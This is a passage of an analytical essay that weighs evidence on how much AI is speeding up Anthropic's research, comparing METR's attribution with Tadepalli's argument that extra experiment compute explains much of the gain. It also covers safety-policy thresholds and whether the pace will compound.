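Random assignment makes this much better evidence than a survey. But it was a pilot with a single task, and AI is unusually well suited to tasks that are scored automatically. It also compared people using one model with people using the next, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI.

Tom's Hardware reports that Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest and vaguest coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May 2026. In another internal test, where models have to speed up training code, the speedup rose from about 3-fold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026. The code in that test must have been very slow to begin with, because real training runs already use too much of their chips' capacity to leave room for a 52-fold gain.

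Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI leads, how well people oversee it, and how they use their compute. Anthropic's August figure for the share of its research that AI leads, 26 percent, relies on ratings by its own models. Automating that share alone could make research at most 1.35 times as fast, so if METR is right, much of the benefit must come from AI helping with work that people still lead.

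That figure has been rising quickly. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over to AI than the work it already leads.

### Tadepalli's reply

Cotra's second step assumes that experiment compute stayed on its earlier trend. On November 28, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that it probably didn't. When researchers can produce far more ideas, each experiment slot becomes more valuable, so the company has a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments or shift some from other uses. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in research compute.

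In the simplest case, a company's researchers become four times as productive and also get four times the compute. With Greenblatt's exponents, labor then accounts for 55 percent of the gain and compute for 45 percent. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, applies this split to the 80 percent that METR attributed to AI, assigning 44 points to AI and 36 to compute. AI alone would then have made progress about 1.4 times as fast, instead of 1.7.

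The split depends on how much extra compute the researchers actually got. Here is how it changes if AI makes labor 4 times as productive:

| Experiment compute, compared with the old trend | Pace of software progress | AI's share of the total acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.1 times | 80% |
| 1.5 times | 2.6 times | 65% |
| 2 times | 2.9 times | 57% |
| 4 times | 4 times | 44% |

Interviews in METR's assessment partly support Tadepalli. One researcher said people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which work. Another said they are limited only by ideas and compute, and no longer by code.

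The weak point, which Tadepalli acknowledges, is the assumption that extra compute always costs the same. Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or divert them from customers and training runs, so each further batch probably costs more than the last. A company facing rising costs would add less compute, and AI would account for more of the acceleration. But costs would have to rise steeply to make a big difference. For AI to account for 80 percent of what labor and compute contributed together, the cost of an extra unit would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. Even then, AI's share of the whole acceleration would be 64 percent, because METR attributed a fifth of it to other causes.

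Anthropic might also have been slow to adjust. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe, since dividing up compute is one of the main things leading laboratories argue about. If labor mattered much more than Greenblatt assumes, AI would get most of the credit whatever happened to compute, but companies spend more on research compute than on research staff, which suggests the opposite.

Tadepalli's argument needs research compute to have grown faster than before, and spending figures are a rough check on that. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But a fourfold yearly trend in total spending doesn't show that growth in research compute sped up.

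Epoch AI estimates that research and training already took about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute budget in 2025. If total spending stayed on trend, research could have received at most 1.7 times its usual amount, and only if Anthropic had stopped serving customers entirely. Making software progress 2.5 times as fast would then still require a labor uplift of about 3.5, and AI's share of the acceleration would be about 60 percent. Anthropic could have exceeded that limit by shrinking its main training runs or buying compute faster, but the full adjustment behind the 44 percent still looks like the extreme case.

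The same reasoning weakens Cotra's inference. If Anthropic gave its researchers extra compute, a smaller labor uplift would explain the same progress. An uplift of 3 or 4 would fit Kwa's analysis of the code much better than an uplift of 10.

METR may have attributed the benefit of extra compute to AI because nobody could have used that compute well without AI. Barlark finds this plausible. The attribution is a defensible way to explain what happened at Anthropic, but it would be misleading as a forecast for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, which could keep the labor uplift but would lose the extra experiments.

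The split also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company meets it if progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of automated research rather than more compute. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had crossed the policy's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

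In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. The company's central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

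### Progress on checkable tasks and on judgment

METR's measurements of public models show less acceleration. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on mostly software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. The horizon was around an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

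A doubling every 3.6 months is only about 1.2 times as fast as the 131-day doubling that Tadepalli used for the period since 2023. The two estimates rely on different tasks, so they are only roughly comparable. They also cover public models from every developer, and METR's figure for AECI fell to 1.4 when METR included every developer. Anthropic might be pulling ahead of other developers with models it hasn't released, or its internal index might exaggerate its progress.

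*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), drawing on an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR also set tasks that call for more judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first result is more relevant here because designing evaluations is ordinary work for an AI researcher. But on coding and optimization, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested, and they are getting better at the hard-to-score tasks too.

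The interviews at Anthropic fit this pattern. AI could not yet, without human help, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw "signs of life". AECI measures only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models now score near the top of many of its benchmarks. METR is unsure how far the doubled pace applies to more open-ended work.

### Whether the pace will keep rising

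Cotra thinks compounding acceleration is a reasonable default, and that naively extrapolating it gives superintelligence within a year. A year of faster progress gives some support for compounding. Ideas were presumably getting harder to find throughout that year, so AI's help must have grown just to sustain the faster pace, unless extra compute made up the difference.

But a laboratory can run at twice its old speed whether r is above or below 1. Estimates based on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* imply that the loop sustains itself only if each extra point on the capabilities index makes research about 7 or 15 percent more productive, depending on how fast software was already improving. METR's trend implies a rise of about 29 points since October 2025. If that rise produced all of Cotra's tenfold uplift, each point added about 8 percent, which is above the lower requirement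 but well below the higher one. If it produced an uplift of 3.5, each point added about 4 percent, which is below both. Anthropic's engineers were already getting some help from AI in October 2025, so the true gains per point are probably smaller.

Anthropic's compute grew enormously while METR was measuring its progress. METR found that experiment compute shouldn't become a serious bottleneck over the next year, but that may be true only because the company can keep buying more. Tadepalli reads the finding that way and concludes that limits on research compute would slow the acceleration more than METR's attribution suggests.
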